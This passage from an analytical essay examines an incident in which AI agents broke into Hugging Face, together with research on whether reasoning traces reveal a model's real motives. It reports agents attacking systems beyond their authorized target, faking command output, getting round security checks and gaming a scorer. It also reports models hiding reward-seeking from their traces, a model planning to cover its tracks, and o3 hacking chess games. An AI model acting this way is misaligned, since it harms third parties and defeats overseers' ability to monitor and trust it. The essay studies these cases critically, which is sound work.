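Much of this depends on what the agents wrote before they acted, and researchers disagree about how closely such written traces match the process that determines a model's answer. In a common experiment, a model gets a multiple-choice question with a hint, such as an answer hidden in the metadata. If the model chooses the hinted answer much more often than it does without the hint, the hint must be influencing it. Summerfield and colleagues report that traces mentioned this influence in only 20–30% of cases.

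Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got a more extreme result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They trained models in six settings where following a misleading hint earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it in their reasoning traces less than 2% of the time. An agent trying to please a scorer is in a worryingly similar situation.

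These experiments show that traces omit real influences. They are weaker evidence that traces include false ones, so what an agent writes should count for more than what it leaves out. Agents that wrote about the scorer and then searched for its source code probably did want to know about the scorer. Their silence about model weights is harder to interpret. Suppose 20 of 100 agents were partly after weights, and each of those 20 had an independent 25% chance of saying so. The chance that none would mention it is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, so silence from all 100 would be strong evidence that fewer agents were after weights. But if training had taught the models never to mention such a wish, their silence would not be evidence either way.

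Summerfield and colleagues describe research in which monitoring models' reasoning traces to prevent cheating seemed to teach the models to keep their intentions out of the traces. Wijk and colleagues note that OpenAI tries to avoid training on traces, which makes this less likely in the Hugging Face case. The agents also wrote about cheating quite openly. At least 96 of them faked the output of some of their own commands, mostly as small tests. But a search of all the transcripts found no agent planning to doctor its reasoning to fool the scorer, and one agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged at all.

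In experiments from 2026, Anthropic edited Mythos 5's reasoning during replays to mention possible harm to real people. Edits made early in a replay prevented most of its attacks on the GitHub project, so what a model writes can affect what it does next. Similar edits had little effect once the attack was under way. A trace written while an agent is choosing a target is therefore probably better evidence of its motive than one from the middle of an attack. PHASEONE10841's note about the GLM-5 dataset is the better kind of evidence because it dates from when the agent was choosing a target.

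Researchers can sometimes check a trace against a model's internal activity. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes a test in which Claude Mythos came across an answer key on a misconfigured machine. Anthropic happened to be using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and the translation was about how the model could cover its tracks. Alexander calls this an existence proof that an AI can know it is breaking the rules and carry on. Such a translation can be wrong, but it gives investigators a second source of evidence. Wijk and colleagues had no such source for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and could not run the research model to get one.

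### Lessons from the chimpanzees

Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI published their paper in July 2025, a year before the breach. They compare research on AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers were delighted, but nobody had worked out how often she would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it. In Nim's 16-sign sentence, he was repeatedly asking for an orange.

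Summerfield and colleagues argue that many studies of AI scheming rely on anecdotes, lack control conditions, don't say clearly what would count as scheming, and use words such as "pretending" without justification. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to get help with a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing, and the transcript is not public. Summerfield and colleagues do not argue that scheming is impossible.

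In another example, researchers reported that models cheated at chess by hacking the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which seems a clear case of cheating. The figure for DeepSeek R1 was 8%. But the researchers' definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and such moves could also come from playing badly.

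The first complaint applies less to the July 2026 evidence than to the TaskRabbit story. Neither investigation reports that anyone suggested Hugging Face to the agents or wrote a scenario to tempt them. Wijk and colleagues also did some of the counting that Terrace did. They traced 93 of 100 random messages from the board to the exact action that had sent them, which suggests that their transcripts cover nearly all the relevant activity.

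Some of the older faults remain. OpenAI allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, so outsiders have to rely on paraphrases for much of the rest. The transcripts also come from agents that found the board. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of the total, and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. We know much less about the others, many of which may have had tasks they could solve. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading, also tended to interpret the transcripts from the agents' point of view, much as Washoe's trainers judged her generously.

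Controls are the weakest part of the evidence. Some comparisons arose by accident. For example, a task that no OpenAI model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely as any other task to come up on the board. This supports the view that agents went to the board because they were stuck, although agents with hard tasks also ran for longer. OpenAI has since run a deliberate comparison and found that its production software and instructions can make agents more than 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym. This result concerns whether agents break in, so it doesn't show which organisation they would choose.

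To find out why the agents chose Hugging Face, investigators would have to run them again with one thing changed. For example, investigators could move the benchmark files, give the hub an unfamiliar name, switch off the message board or tell the agents how the scorer worked. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to rerun the models involved in such incidents, and ideally to remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. Removing training data could help distinguish a habit from a goal pursued afresh, but it would require retraining a model. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted access, so even the simpler tests may have to use other models.

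The record is mixed on the remaining two complaints. The AI agents that tagged motives used overlapping categories, and nobody had said in advance which pattern of tags would favour one explanation over another. Wijk and colleagues describe agents as altruistic and excited, which are the sort of words Summerfield and colleagues distrust. But a phrase such as "wanted information about the scorer" is better supported than "pretending" often is, because the agents' beliefs about the scorer led them to do things we would not otherwise expect. "Excited" has less support, since an agent that writes "OH MY GOD!" on finding a message board may only be writing what a person would write.

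### Whether the agents went rogue

The public argument about goals began before most of this evidence came out. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley compared the agents to a dog told to fetch a ball by someone who has left the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there, and we would say only that we had underestimated how literally it would take the task. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, went further, saying "Models don't have intent; humans have the intent".

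Haggstrom disputed almost none of Buckley's facts, but he objected that "didn't go rogue" suggests there is no need to worry. He compared the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys the world in doing so. The maximiser also never replaces its objective with one of its own. If that means it hasn't gone rogue, then it is not very reassuring to hear that an AI hasn't gone rogue.

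Scott Alexander made much the same reply on Astral Codex Ten, saying that the AI doing what it was told was "how misalignment was always going to work". He recalled that critics had argued language models made the paperclip story obsolete, because they only predict text and so mostly imitate people. Those who still worried had replied that training models on long tasks would give them goals. Alexander saw the breach as a textbook case of this.

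Up to this point, the two sides disagree mainly about the word "rogue", and they could still disagree about it while agreeing on everything the agents did. Buckley uses it for an AI that develops its own agenda, while Haggstrom and Alexander are willing to use it for one that pursues its assigned goal by means its developers would never have accepted. OpenAI avoided the word in August and called the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

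But all three men also assumed that the agents were only doing what OpenAI had told them to do, and that now looks doubtful. OpenAI had told each agent to use one particular flaw, and some agents wrote that they had permission to attack only the target program's server. Unlike a dog that runs through an open gate, those agents knew that other places were off limits. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, an aim that nobody at OpenAI had given them, even if it grew out of training in teamwork. This falls short of the moustache-twirling agenda in Buckley's image, but it is more than taking an instruction literally.

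Hulme's claim also depends partly on what "intent" means. If intent requires consciousness, or purposes that did not come from someone else, nothing in the transcripts could show that the agents had it. In Dennett's sense, they had it to the extent that attributing beliefs and desires to them predicts what they did, which in the case of the scorer it does considerably well. That people trained the models doesn't settle whether they had intent, since people also build chess computers and still try to beat them by working out what they are trying to do.

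Alexander also cites a distinction by Samuel Hammond that depends more on facts. Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control, and says the agents at Hugging Face were merely misbehaving. They got out of their test environment, but neither investigation reports that their weights left OpenAI's machines. They often tried to get round automated security checks, usually because a check blocked their next step. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about avoiding detection by people, though they are not confident that their searches would have caught subtler attempts.
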